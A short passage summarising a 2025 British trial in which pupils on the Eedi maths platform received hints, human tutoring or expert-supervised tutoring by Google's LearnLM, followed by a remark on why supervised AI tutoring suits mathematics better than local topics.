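In a British trial, AI tutored well under close supervision. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes how pupils who had made a mistake on Eedi, an online mathematics platform, got either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. After a hint, 65.4% solved the problem on the second attempt, compared with 91.2% after a chat with a human tutor. Pupils who chatted with Google's LearnLM, whose sessions experts supervised, did about as well as those with human tutors.

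Mathematics suits this arrangement because one expert can supervise lessons for pupils anywhere. A chatbot lesson on the tin mines around Weldborough would need a supervisor who knows the area, and few places besides a nearby school are likely to have one.
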